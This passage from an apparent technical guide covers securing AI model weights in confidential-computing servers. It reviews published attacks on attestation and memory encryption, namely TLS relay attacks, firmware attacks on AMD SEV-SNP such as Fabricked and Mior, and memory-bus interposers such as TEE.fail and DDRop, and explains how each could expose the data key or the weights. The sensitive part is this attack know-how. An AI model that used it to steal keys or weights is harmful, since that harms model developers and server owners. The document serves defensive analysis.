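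Method 4 requires more from the attacker. He needs a copy of the server's private key, because the report identifies the matching public key and the server has to sign part of the handshake with the private key. He also needs the private key to exploit the flaw in Cocos AI, a confidential-computing system that used method 6. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, he might extract it through physical access to the server, a side channel or a flaw in how the processor runs instructions ahead of time. The entry appeared in March 2026, when no patch was available. Updated firmware and stricter checks could reduce the risk but not remove it.

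An ordinary security review can miss this kind of flaw. According to Sardar's message to the engineers who maintain TLS, *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (2026), Trail of Bits had assessed Meta's private AI processing system without finding the relay attack. Trail of Bits didn't use formal methods such as ProVerif in its review.

The vulnerability has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, compare this with lower scores for several hardware attacks and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is shaky because two of the attacks they list have no score.

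Their list of 14 published advisories also needs care, because three entries cover the same flaw in Cocos AI, and the one with the highest score concerns a failure to detect substituted software images, not a relay. In a more instructive entry, Cocos AI could accept an AMD report whose user field was empty or missing. A broker with the same bug would skip the last two terms of the release rule.

By September 2026, one affected company, Privasys, had moved to a different design. Sardar and colleagues still considered the systems from Meta and Edgeless Systems vulnerable.

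### When a relay exposes the weight key

If the broker sends the data key over attested TLS and the report contains only a nonce, attacker 3 can get the key without breaking the TEE. He controls the network, so he can put his own machine between the broker and the CVM. He already has the encrypted files, so with the key he can decrypt all 70 GB on any computer.

If the report identifies the server's public key, an attacker has to steal the matching private key before a relay will work. An attacker who can read enough of the CVM's memory to steal it may also be able to take the data key or the weights directly, so the relay gains him less. But the private key is tiny compared with the weights, so a leak too small to expose them might still reveal it. The private key may also exist outside the CVM, for example if another system supplies it at start-up.

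A weak source of randomness is another danger. The guest's software usually generates its own key, and the processor signs whatever the guest puts in the report without checking how the key was made. Sardar and colleagues cite some AMD Zen 5 processors that could return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success. A copied or restored virtual machine could also generate the same key twice. Sardar and colleagues don't claim that either problem has broken an attested TLS system.

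Encrypting the data key to *pk*, as in step 8, defeats a simple relay, because the attacker receives only ciphertext. This protection depends on the private key staying secret, so the loader should generate a new key pair inside the CVM at every start and use it for nothing else. The seven-method analysis covers only a TEE that acts as the TLS server, so it doesn't directly apply to the prototype from Bartock and colleagues, in which the CVM contacts the broker.

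Diverting the request to another genuine TEE is a smaller threat. *TEE Anchor* argues that it matters only if the second machine is exposed to physical attack. An administrator who can't enter the cloud company's data centre could divert the request to approved hardware at home and open that machine instead, which would turn attacker 3 into attacker 4. If the intended server is in the customer's own building, he may already have physical access to it and gain nothing from the diversion.

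As their main defence, Sardar and colleagues propose attesting after the handshake. Both ends of a finished connection can calculate a value from its session secrets. The CVM puts this value in its report, and the client compares it with the value it calculated. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the client and the CVM, which produce different values, so a relayed report won't match. Sardar and colleagues believe this can tie the report to the key that protects the data. But in a talk on the earlier identity-crisis work, Sardar said their proposed protocol was still undergoing formal analysis.

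Other proposals change less of the existing software. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TLSLatch, which needs no changes to the application. TLSLatch attests that the server's temporary contribution to the shared secret came from inside the CVM, and it holds back outgoing traffic until that check succeeds.

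Van Lare, who works for Anjuna, which sells a product based on this approach, recommends attesting first, giving the approved TEE a secret, and using that secret to set up the connection. This approach protects later connections, but the first secret still has to reach the right TEE. Identifying the TEE's public key in the attestation report solves that problem, provided the private key stays secret.

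### Who runs the verifier and the key service

An administrator who controls the broker doesn't need to deceive it. In NVIDIA's flow, the model provider uploads the keys and the release policy to an on-premises key management service, which also contains the broker. This suits a customer whose servers can't connect to the internet, but it may put the key and the encrypted files in the same building, under the same staff's control.

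NVIDIA's flow doesn't specify what protects the key service from the host administrator, and its threat model excludes a compromised administrator of the key service. If one person runs both the host and the key service, they can take the data key without attacking the TEE.

In the sample setup in the draft from Bartock and colleagues, a settings file for the broker contains its administrator's name and password and places the key management system on the same machine as the broker. That system gives the broker the data key before the broker encrypts it for the CVM, so anyone who can read the broker's memory can take the key. This may be acceptable in a demonstration, but on a customer's ordinary server it would give root access to the weights.

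A developer could ask for separate administrators, who would have to collude to get the key. A hardware security module, a device that uses keys without revealing them, would prevent simple copying of the key. However, like a TPM, it doesn't help if an administrator can command it to release the key. The release rule would have to run inside the device, or the device would have to accept commands only from a broker that the administrator can't change.

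The key service could also run in its own TEE, and the developer could verify its attestation before uploading the key. A flaw in that type of TEE might then expose both the service and the model. The administrator could restore an old copy of the service's disk, including an old list of approved firmware, unless the service keeps a record of the latest version number that he can't reset.

| Where the key service runs | Can the host administrator get the key from it? | Works without the internet? | Can the developer refuse the next start? |
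|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's site | Only with help from the developer's staff or by breaking in | No | Yes |
| Independent company's site | Only with that company's help or by breaking in | No | Yes, through that company |
| Customer's ordinary server, same administrator | Yes | Yes | No |
| Customer's ordinary server, separate administrator | With that person's help, or by opening the server | Yes | Only if the separate administrator cooperates |
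| Customer's server, in an attested TEE | Not while the TEE holds | Yes | Only if a policy update can reach it and the administrator can't undo it |

For a valuable model, the developer should run the key service itself or have an independent company run it. If the customer insists on an isolated network, an attested key service is the best remaining option, although it relies on mostly the same protections as the model server.

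The developer must also trust whoever runs the verifier, because a dishonest verifier can approve a false report. In the NIST prototype, Intel provides both the processor and the verification service. The developer already has to trust Intel's processor, so using Intel's verifier adds fairly little risk of theft, but an outage at the service could prevent the model from starting.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

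In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, published the Weight Custody Manifest as an open standard for release conditions. The developer uses it to state what the receiving server must prove before it can decrypt the weights. Despite its name, it serves a different purpose from the signed list of files in a bundle. OPAQUE published a developer preview of the specification, software for using it, and a test suite.

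Help Net Security describes an exchange close to the nine steps above. The protected program asks the broker for a single-use challenge. The processor's report ties the challenge to the program's measurement, a transport key and that launch, as does the GPU's report if the policy requires one. The broker checks the certificate chains, signatures, revocation status and freshness before it encrypts the data key for the program. This exchange therefore includes the "same launch" and "receiving key" terms that NVIDIA's list leaves out.

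A shared format could make policies easier to compare and audit. A customer could see the conditions before buying the server, and a developer could apply the same conditions through several brokers. But the format doesn't protect the broker, and someone who can read the data key there can ignore the manifest.

### Withdrawing a key

OPAQUE also lets developers withdraw access if the conditions change. Suppose a broker releases the data key on 1 March, an attacker copies it on 10 March, and the developer withdraws access on 1 April after learning of a firmware flaw. The broker will refuse the server's next request, but the attacker still has his copy of the key. If he also has the encrypted files, he can decrypt them.

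An honest server may also keep running for months, because the loader needs the broker only at start-up. The developer can limit this by approving only a loader that attests again every day and shuts down if the broker refuses or doesn't answer. The loader would need a clock that the host can't slow down or turn back. Even then, the server could use the weights for up to a day after the withdrawal.

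A new data key for the next release protects only the new weights. Re-encrypting the old weights under a new key protects copies made from then on, but the old key still opens the old files. Withdrawal is therefore most useful when the developer learns of a flaw before anyone has exploited it.

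## Attacks through the host's software and firmware

All eight conditions for releasing the key depend on the processor to keep the CVM's memory private and to describe the CVM accurately. Since 2025, researchers have broken both protections in AMD SEV-SNP without opening the server. Their attacks assume attacker 3, the administrator who controls the hypervisor and, for some attacks, the boot firmware. A customer who owns the server has that control from the day it arrives.

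### Fabricked

SEV-SNP's page-ownership table stops the hypervisor from writing to a guest's memory. The table is stored in ordinary memory, so some of its entries have to protect the table itself. AMD's security processor writes those entries when SEV-SNP starts, and the design assumes that those writes reach memory.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that a malicious host can break this assumption. The parts of an AMD server chip exchange data over an internal network called Infinity Fabric. The boot firmware sets some of the network's routes each time the server starts, because it knows which devices the motherboard has. AMD doesn't trust this firmware but relies on it to request that the routes be locked. The researchers altered the firmware so that it left the routes unlocked.

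The firmware still couldn't change the routes to memory, which have separate protection, but it could change the routes to devices. The network checked the device routes first when it handled the security processor's memory requests, so its writes to memory disappeared. SEV-SNP then reported a normal start even though the hypervisor controlled the table.

Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports a success rate of 100 per cent, with no need to run code in the guest. The researchers demonstrated two consequences, and either would expose a sealed model:

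- The host can switch on debugging in a CVM that has already passed attestation, and then decrypt its memory without the guest noticing. The "debug off" condition is true when the broker checks it and false afterwards. The administrator can copy the data key while the loader is using it, or the weights on their way to the GPU. Once the weights are on the GPU, the administrator can probably still get them, because the CVM controls the GPU and the host can now alter the CVM's memory.
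- The host can forge an attestation report, so that a malicious image has the measurement of an approved one. The image puts the attacker's public key in the report, and the broker sends the data key to the attacker. The GPU's report gives no warning, because the GPU is working properly.

A developer who ships a sealed bundle has accepted from the outset that the host may be hostile. A reader of the Tom's Hardware article objected that anyone with a hostile host has bigger problems, which may be true of an ordinary company but does not fit this case.

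Schlüter and colleagues confirmed the attack on an EPYC 9135, a server processor from AMD's Zen 5 generation. They didn't test it on Zen 3 or Zen 4 because they had no suitable motherboard. They also didn't rent cloud machines, because providers restrict firmware changes and a mistake could have disabled the machine. AMD has issued fixes for all three generations. It learned of the flaw in August 2025, released the main firmware updates in November and December, and published its guidance in April 2026.

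### Why the Fabricked fix did not stop Mior

*Mior* (2026), also from ETH Zurich, attacks the same table by redirecting the security processor's writes to a device that the attacker controls. The device in the tests was a graphics card, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The researchers believe that the security processor reads its values back to check them. In Fabricked the writes vanished, so this check should detect the loss. But a graphics card can store the values and return them correctly, so the check passes while part of the real table stays empty.

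The researchers describe Mior as a flaw unrelated to Fabricked or its fix, and it also works on earlier firmware without that fix. The fix evidently closed one way of diverting the writes and left another open. In both cases, the host could still influence how the security processor's data was routed.

Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the boot firmware, plus a device such as a graphics card, which an AI server usually has. In tests on an EPYC 9135, the researchers turned on debugging in a CVM that prohibited it, then read and changed its memory. The Hacker News reports that this worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, a malicious CVM produced attestation reports with a harmless CVM's measurement. The researchers think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be affected but did not test them.

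AMD lists security-processor firmware dated 12 August 2026 that fixes Mior, and it planned to send server makers a complete platform update in December. The attack became public in November, so customers who rely on their server maker for updates had to wait at least several weeks after that for the update.

### Other attacks on the security processor

*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that requires control of only the hypervisor, with no changes to the boot firmware. Processor cores often hold the latest version of some data in their caches while memory still contains an older one. The security processor normally checks the caches before it uses the data, but the hypervisor could change a setting to stop this check, so the security processor used outdated data. The host could then forge the record that contains a guest's measurement and debug policy.

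Staleus worked every time on one Zen 4 and one Zen 5 processor. Schlüter and Shinde report full read and write access to a CVM that had passed attestation. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes the effect more cautiously, saying it could undermine guest integrity.

Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) found in *BREAKFAST* that a hypervisor could move the addresses of the chip's internal devices, such as the power management unit, to make the security processor write values the attacker had chosen. The earlier *RMPocalypse* (2025) exploited the moment when the security processor was still setting up the page-ownership table, and affected Zen 3, 4 and 5.

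SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* gives that flaw a severity score of 6.0 out of 10, although its discoverers say it compromises every confidential-computing guarantee. The scoring system lowers a flaw's score if the attacker needs administrator privileges. That reduction makes no sense for a sealed bundle, because the administrator is the attacker.

These five attacks have different causes and need separate fixes, but all of them exploit the security processor's dependence on memory or connections that the host can influence. A developer should expect more attacks of this kind, even on a fully updated server.

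StackWarp interferes with the running guest rather than the security processor. The host corrupts the guest's stack pointer, which a program uses to keep track of its place in memory. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the flaw affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 and lets an attacker get past password checks and run code in the guest's kernel. Kernel access would expose both the data key and the weights.

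The attacker can also use a single faulty signature to recover an RSA-2048 private key, a type commonly used to prove a server's identity. This would supply the stolen private key that some of the relay attacks on attested TLS require. AMD released processor updates in July and October 2025.

### Skyfall and the size of the secret

*SKYFALL*, a study by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google due to appear at the security conference IEEE S&P in 2027, describes an attack that reads guest data but does not change it. The attack exploits a shortcut in AMD's caches. To find data quickly, the processor guesses where it is from a short code calculated from the data's address. Two addresses can have the same code, so a program that requests one piece of data can briefly affect the processor in ways that reveal another.

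The protection fails because the processor doesn't always clear a CVM's data from the cache. When a hypervisor deliberately makes a CVM fail to start, part of the CVM's saved state remains and the hypervisor can read it. The Hacker News reports that the researchers recovered register values (the small pieces of data a processor is working on) and a disk-encryption key.

To get the key, the researchers changed the test guest so that it paused when the key was in the registers. A developer's approved image would not pause there, but the researchers say a real attacker could use a known technique to advance the guest in small steps until the key appears. Skyfall can also read the guest's memory, though with tight restrictions.

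The speed of a leak matters far more for the weights than for the key. The example model's 70 GB is about 2.2 billion times the size of its 32-byte data key. The time to copy either one is simply:

time = size ÷ leakage rate

The rates below are illustrations, not measurements of Skyfall or any other attack.

| Leakage rate | 32-byte data key | 70 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 byte per second | 32 seconds | About 2,200 years |
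| 1,000 bytes per second | 0.03 seconds | About 2.2 years |
| 1 million bytes per second | Almost instant | About 19 hours |

A leak so slow that copying the weights would take centuries can still reveal the data key in under a minute if it reaches the right bytes, because the key is so small. The administrator already has the encrypted files and can use the key to decrypt them elsewhere. Other small secrets are nearly as useful. The loader's private key decrypts the broker's reply, which the administrator can record from the network. The GPU session keys could decrypt a recording of the weights made as they passed through the bounce buffer.

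The loader should erase the data key as soon as it has decrypted the last chunk, but the administrator can restart the CVM and try again. Each attempt requires a new key release, so the broker should count the requests and suspend releases to a server that restarts unusually often.

Power measurements can also reveal keys. AMD's summary of PowerHooK describes an attack that makes the guest repeat the same operation and recovers bytes of an AES key from the processor's own power readings. AMD regards the attack as a new way to exploit known weaknesses and says it depends on an interface for which SEV-SNP has a supported configuration.

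### Reading encrypted memory

Under SEV-SNP, a host that can read a guest's encrypted memory can tell when a value repeats without decrypting it. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) recovered guest data by also using the hypervisor's ability to move encrypted pages. The encryption depends on the address, so moving pages gives the host more ciphertexts to compare.

HyperTheft, a 2024 attack, reportedly recovered neural network weights through ciphertext side channels. The attack looks less dangerous for current sealed-bundle designs, in which the GPU does most of the calculations. The host can't read the GPU's protected memory, even in encrypted form, and the weights pass through the CVM's memory mainly during loading. A model that runs partly on the CPU would be more exposed.

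AMD has also added ciphertext hiding, an option that blocks the hypervisor from reading encrypted guest memory. This denies these attacks the ciphertext they compare, so a developer should require it where the processor supports it. It doesn't stop every attack, however. Mior's debugging and attestation tests both succeeded with ciphertext hiding on, because the security processor itself did the decrypting or signed the false report.

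| Attack | Assumption it breaks | Control needed | Reported processors | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | The security processor's writes reach memory | Hypervisor and boot firmware | Tested on Zen 5; fixes also cover Zen 3 and 4 | Firmware, November and December 2025 |
| Staleus | The security processor sees the latest data | Hypervisor | Tested on Zen 4 and 5 | AMD has issued an advisory |
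| Mior | The security processor's writes reach memory, and its checks would notice if they didn't | Hypervisor, boot firmware and a device | Tested on Zen 5; 3 and 4 potentially affected | Firmware dated August 2026; platform update planned for December |
| StackWarp | The host can't alter the guest's execution | Hypervisor | Zen 1 to 5 | Processor updates, July and October 2025 |
| Skyfall | The processor clears a guest's data from the cache | Hypervisor | AMD EPYC | Processor update dated August 2026; platform update planned for November |

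### Intel and NVIDIA

More attacks are known against AMD than against Intel TDX partly because outsiders can examine more of AMD's design, so the longer list does not show that TDX is safer. Schlüter and colleagues considered studying how Intel checks its own internal network, but gave up because the mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. AMD publishes more documentation and an open-source version of some start-up code, which gave them a starting point.

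Schlüter and Shinde say that Staleus does not apply to TDX, because TDX doesn't base its security on a separate processor like AMD's. There could still be a flaw in the TDX module or in the way Intel configures its chips.

TDX leaks some information to the host's software. AMD's *TDXRay*, a response to research on Intel's TDX, describes tools that trace which memory a TDX guest uses, down to individual cache lines (blocks of 64 bytes). Such a trace contains no weights, but it could reveal a secret if the guest's software chose memory addresses according to that secret. AMD therefore recommends programs whose timing and memory use don't depend on secrets. AMD considers these techniques known and outside SEV-SNP's threat model, so the recommendation applies to both companies' processors.

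Researchers have forged TDX attestation reports too, but De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, needed an interposer to do it.

None of the leaks that Gu and colleagues found on NVIDIA's H100 exposed weights. However, the model can still be exposed even if NVIDIA's protection works perfectly, because an attacker who controls the CVM through a flaw in the AMD or Intel processor also controls its GPU.

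### How a patch reaches the broker

A security fix protects the key only after several parties have acted. The chip maker releases it, the server maker usually builds it into a platform update, and the host administrator installs the update and restarts the machine. The processor's attestation report then shows a newer version, but the developer still has to raise the minimum version in the release policy. Until then, the broker will keep sending keys to servers without the fix.

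AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives the minimum versions that a verifier should accept after Fabricked. AMD writes them in hexadecimal, and the table converts them to decimal.

| Processor series | Minimum SEV-SNP firmware version in the report | Release date |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 (Zen 3) | 29, with an additional mitigation bit | 2 December 2025 |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 (Zen 4) | 28 | 15 December 2025 |
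| EPYC 9005 (Zen 5) | 5 | 26 November 2025 |

The numbering differs between generations, so a single minimum would not work for every server. With a minimum of 5, the broker would accept a vulnerable EPYC 9004 with version 27, while a minimum of 28 would make it refuse an EPYC 9005 with version 5, which has the fix. The policy has to identify the processor model first and then apply the minimum for that model.

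The honest server in the earlier attestation example had firmware version 25 and met the policy's minimum of 24. If it were an EPYC 9004, it would be vulnerable to Fabricked and would fail an updated policy until its owner installed version 28.

A verifier that checks only the SEV-SNP firmware version would miss the signs of two fixes. According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, the fix for StackWarp appears in a different field, the version of the processor's microcode (the low-level instructions that control how it works). AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists a "platform info bit" as the sign of a fix for an attack that requires physical access.

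Raising the minimum can also lock out honest customers. Customers had more than three months to update before Fabricked became public. With Mior, a developer who raised the minimum in November would have refused servers whose manufacturers had not yet supplied the platform update, unless their owners could install AMD's August firmware separately. A developer who waited would have kept releasing keys to machines with a publicly known flaw. For a valuable model, refusal is the better choice, and the contract should warn the customer that an urgent patch may stop the service.

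### Whether a forged report can lie about its version

The firmware condition is useful against these attacks only if a server with old firmware can't report a newer version. The published Fabricked and Mior forgeries changed the identity of the guest, but AMD's genuine firmware still produced and signed the reports, so the firmware version in them should have been correct. In that case, the broker would reject a server with vulnerable firmware as out of date, even if its report falsely showed that it was running the developer's approved image.

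AMD's signing keys add a second barrier. The processor derives its usual signing key from a secret in the chip and the versions of its firmware. A report that lists version 28 must be signed with the version 28 key, which version 27 firmware should be unable to derive. If an administrator reinstalls old firmware, the processor derives the old key again.

These barriers are weaker if the attacker can run code inside the security processor. In May, AMD (2026) disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-61972, that might let an administrator do this, though AMD does not say that anyone has forged a firmware version. If the attacker's code could obtain the chip secret from which the signing keys are derived, the attacker could sign a report showing any firmware version, and requiring a minimum version would not help. The developer would have to stop accepting that chip.

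Requiring a minimum firmware version also can't exclude servers with a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. AMD learned of Fabricked in August 2025 and released its first fix on 26 November. During those three months, a policy that required the latest firmware would still have accepted vulnerable servers.

### Keys released before the patch

Suppose a customer with an EPYC 9135 received a data key in the summer of 2025. The server passed every check, but the administrator could have used Fabricked to copy the key. Raising the minimum in December would not affect a copy already made. The developer cannot tell from the reports whether a copy exists, because a forged report from that summer looks the same as a genuine one.

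New data keys protect only later releases, so the developer has to decide whether to treat the old weights as stolen. The technical evidence can't settle this, so the decision depends on how much the customer would have gained from stealing them and whether the necessary skills were available.

The developer must decide separately what to do about servers that are already running. Fabricked and Mior interfere with SEV-SNP as it starts, so an administrator who hasn't already used them must restart SEV-SNP to do so, which ends the running CVM. The next CVM has to request the key again, and the broker can refuse. StackWarp works on a CVM that is already running, so against attacks of that kind the developer has to make existing CVMs shut down until the server has the fix. The daily attestation check described earlier is one way to do this.

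## Attacks that need physical access to the server

A firmware update can fix a flaw in AMD's security processor, but it can't change how a server processor encrypts its memory. Two weaknesses in that encryption have let researchers compromise fully updated machines with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. Attacker 4, the administrator who can also open the case, can use one.

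The hardware in a large cloud company's data centre is difficult to reach. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance at Google's sites, and argues that an interposer attack there would involve enough people to leave traces or produce a whistleblower. The post also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google and argues that a cloud company has no business reason to steal from its customers, because one whistleblower could ruin it.

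Neither argument applies to a server in the customer's own building. The administrator may own the machine, and any guards work for the same company. He can spend a whole weekend on the attack, or practise first on a second server of the same model. The customer risks a lawsuit only if the developer finds out. In *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, warns that buyers of on-premises systems may not realise that physical attacks are out of scope. With a sealed bundle, the developer has more reason to worry about this than the buyer, since the buyer may be the attacker.

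### Deterministic encryption

Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same value written to the same address again produces the same ciphertext. AMD's ciphertext hiding and Intel's TDX stop the hypervisor from reading that ciphertext, but an interposer can still read it from the memory bus.

Suppose a program in a CVM writes a secret to one address, one bit at a time. At that address, a 0 always encrypts to 8f and a 1 to c2. (Real ciphertexts are 16 bytes long.) The attacker first watches the program handle data he already knows and notes the two ciphertexts. Later he records c2, 8f, c2, c2 and reads off 1011 without learning the encryption key. If the processor mixed a fresh random number into every write, the four writes would give four unrelated ciphertexts, and he could not match them to the ones he had noted.

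This kind of dictionary works only when a value has few possibilities. A 16-byte block of the example model holds sixteen 8-bit weights, which allows 2^128 combinations, too many to list their ciphertexts in advance. Keys are more exposed, even though they are random, because software may process a key a few bits at a time.

### Missing freshness

Memory freshness is the guarantee that a read returns the latest value written. TDX and SEV-SNP don't provide it against someone who can interfere with the memory itself.

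Suppose the guest has a remote-login setting that is 1 (allowed) during set-up and 0 (refused) afterwards. At the setting's memory address, 1 encrypts to a7 and 0 encrypts to 3e.

| Step | Memory works normally | An interposer drops the write |
|---|---|---|
| During set-up | Memory holds a7 | Memory holds a7 |
| The guest writes 0 | Memory holds 3e | Memory still holds a7 |
| The guest reads the setting | 0, login refused | 1, login allowed |

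The old ciphertext still decrypts correctly. A check value stored beside it would not help, because the old data and the old check value still match. An administrator who serves last year's bundle exploits the same weakness. In principle, a version number that he can't roll back would fix both problems.

A server has too much memory for the processor to store a counter for every block internally. One terabyte contains about 15.6 billion blocks of 64 bytes, and an 8-byte counter for each would fill 125 GB. The counters therefore have to go into the same exposed memory, where they need protection too. Intel once stored and protected counters this way on PCs in SGX, its older TEE for isolating a single program. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, explains that when Intel moved SGX to servers, it raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB but gave up both replay protection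 and non-deterministic encryption.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

Researchers demonstrated both weaknesses in autumn 2025 on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory.

WireTap is a passive attack. According to Intel, the researchers used it to build a dictionary of ciphertexts for data that can take only a few values. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that they extracted an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of equipment. They then forged an attestation report, joined the test network of Secret, a blockchain that runs programs on private data, and received the secret seed that its members share. A key broker for a sealed bundle works in much the same way as that network, releasing a secret after checking a report.

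Battering RAM uses an interposer in the path of memory traffic to redirect protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, which lets him corrupt or replay encrypted memory under SGX and SEV-SNP (The Hacker News, 2025). KU Leuven, where much of the team works, puts the cost at less than 50 euros. Intel and AMD had responded to the team's earlier attack, BadRAM, with software fixes, but Battering RAM showed that the underlying hardware was still vulnerable.

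### TEE.fail

TEE.fail, made public on 28 October 2025, extended passive listening to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000, and say that a hobbyist could do the same. The attacker must also control the operating system, as attacker 4 does. The time needed is short enough for a maintenance visit, with accounts ranging from three minutes, in a passage in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), to about 15 minutes, in the forum post on physical integrity.

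On Intel machines, trust in every TDX and SGX report depends on one Intel-signed program, which certifies the keys that sign the reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted that program's key from a fully updated server with Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate". To make a signature, the program used a secret number, a few bits at a time, to choose entries from a table. A dictionary of the encrypted entries showed which ones it chose, and a single signing operation revealed enough to recover the key. With the key, they could sign any TDX or SGX report they liked, on any computer.

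The attackers tried the forged reports on dstack, a platform for running containers in TEEs. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection. The attackers had presented an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own. That GPU's report was accurate, so NVIDIA's hardware had not failed.

The results against AMD were somewhat less severe. On a Zen 5 processor with ciphertext hiding, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a CVM. They don't claim to have extracted AMD's attestation key, so this result alone doesn't let anyone forge SEV-SNP reports. But, as with StackWarp, a stolen signing key could give an attacker what some of the relay attacks on attested TLS require.

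### How far one stolen key reaches

An attacker with a stolen Intel attestation key can meet all eight conditions of the release rule without running a TEE, by pairing a forged processor report with a genuine GPU report. The broker then encrypts the data key to the attacker, who can decrypt the 70 GB of weights on an ordinary computer.

He does not need physical access to the server that runs the model. If the broker accepts any up-to-date Intel processor, he can buy a server, extract the processor's key at home, and use it with a copy of the encrypted files taken from elsewhere. Attacker 1, who has stolen only a disk, could therefore obtain the model with help from someone who has never been in the building. The stolen key would also work against other developers whose brokers accept that processor, until Intel or the developers revoke it. If customers' copies share a data key, an attacker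 who tricks the broker into releasing it once can decrypt all of them.

Protecting Intel's key better would not be enough. In a separate attack on Secret, Chuang and colleagues took a member's private key directly from the program that held it, without attacking the attestation system, and so obtained the master key for the whole network. The equivalent target in a sealed bundle is the loader's private key. An attacker who took it could decrypt a recorded reply from the broker, even though every attestation report was genuine.

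### DDRop

In September 2026, De Meulemeester and colleagues published DDRop, which exploits the lack of freshness protection on DDR5 memory. Their interposer discards chosen writes to memory without triggering a processor error. The parts cost $159. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), it is the first interposer attack to tamper with DDR5 memory operations, and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. TEE.fail had to slow the memory down, which someone might notice, but DDRop runs at full speed. The attacker needs one brief visit to fit the interposer and does everything else in software.

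When the TDX module clears the space for a new page table, DDRop drops the write, and entries that the attacker prepared beforehand stay in place. A CVM that he controls can then reach any address in the server's memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues demonstrated two ways to use this:

- The attacker switches on debugging in someone else's CVM and copies its memory in plaintext. He can only overwrite the setting with noise, so each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success. Afterwards he restores the original contents, and the victim continues with its attestation status unchanged.
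- He starts a malicious CVM of his own and replaces its launch measurement with that of an approved image. The TDX module then signs a valid report with the false measurement.

Fabricked had the same two consequences on AMD, and either would expose a sealed model. TDX's optional, stronger cryptographic integrity mode prevents the debugging attack. It does not prevent the easier attack, forging the measurement, because the malicious CVM's records are encrypted under the attacker's own key.

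Unlike TEE.fail, DDRop does not extract the signing key from the processor, so the forgery works only on a server with the interposer in place. Raising the minimum firmware version would not exclude that server, because its firmware is genuine and current.

SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on SEV-SNP is more limited. De Meulemeester and colleagues say DDRop can interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD, but they claim forged attestation only for TDX. This favours AMD, though the firmware attacks of the past year count against it. SC Media also reports that no simple software patch is feasible. The researchers have released their designs and code, so an attacker no longer needs to repeat their work.

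DDRop contradicts a claim in Asad and Grunseid's benchmark of Blackwell GPUs, which appeared three months earlier. In a background paragraph on the TEE in their TDX server, they write that the hardware detects tampering by replay, corruption or remapping. This is roughly right for an attacker who controls only the hypervisor but wrong for one with an interposer, and Intel had said in 2025 that its memory encryption offers no replay protection against physical attackers. Asad and Grunseid did not test the claim, so their paper is not evidence that the hardware detects replay. Their performance figures are unaffected.

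| Attack | Memory | Reported cost | What the interposer does | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Reads | SGX signing key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Redirects reads and writes | Access to memory protected by SGX; also breaks SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Reads | Intel attestation key; signing keys from inside an AMD CVM |
| DDRop | DDR5 | Under $200 | Drops writes | Control of TDX machines and forged TDX reports; limited effect on SEV-SNP |

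### The vendors' position

Intel and AMD don't dispute the results. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by pointing to its 2021 paper, in which it had already said that its memory encryption doesn't protect against such attacks. It decided not to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. Intel kept the same position for DDR5 in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that it plans no mitigation. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop, according to SC Media.

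The researchers reply that this leaves out the party that confidential computing is supposed to protect against. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that the technology promises protection even from the cloud provider, and that a technician or contractor could install an interposer in one short visit. Someone could also plant one while the server is in transit. Chuang and colleagues write that vendors assume whoever operates the data centre will guard it, while many applications use TEEs to remove the need to trust the operator.

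The vendors have a reasonable case when the customer rents from a cloud company and trusts it to guard the building, and they stated the limit years before anyone exploited it so cheaply. But a sealed bundle on a customer's premises needs protection from the building's owner, and Intel and AMD have both said that they don't offer it. Their decision also leaves no fix to install, so a vulnerable server keeps its "UpToDate" status, and a broker that relies on this status will never refuse the server because of these attacks.

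### Accepting only listed processors

The developer can record the identity of each processor before delivery and have the broker refuse all others. This stops an attacker who extracts a key from a server he bought for the purpose. If the developer also records which models each processor may receive, a key stolen from one customer's server can't unlock a model supplied only to another customer.

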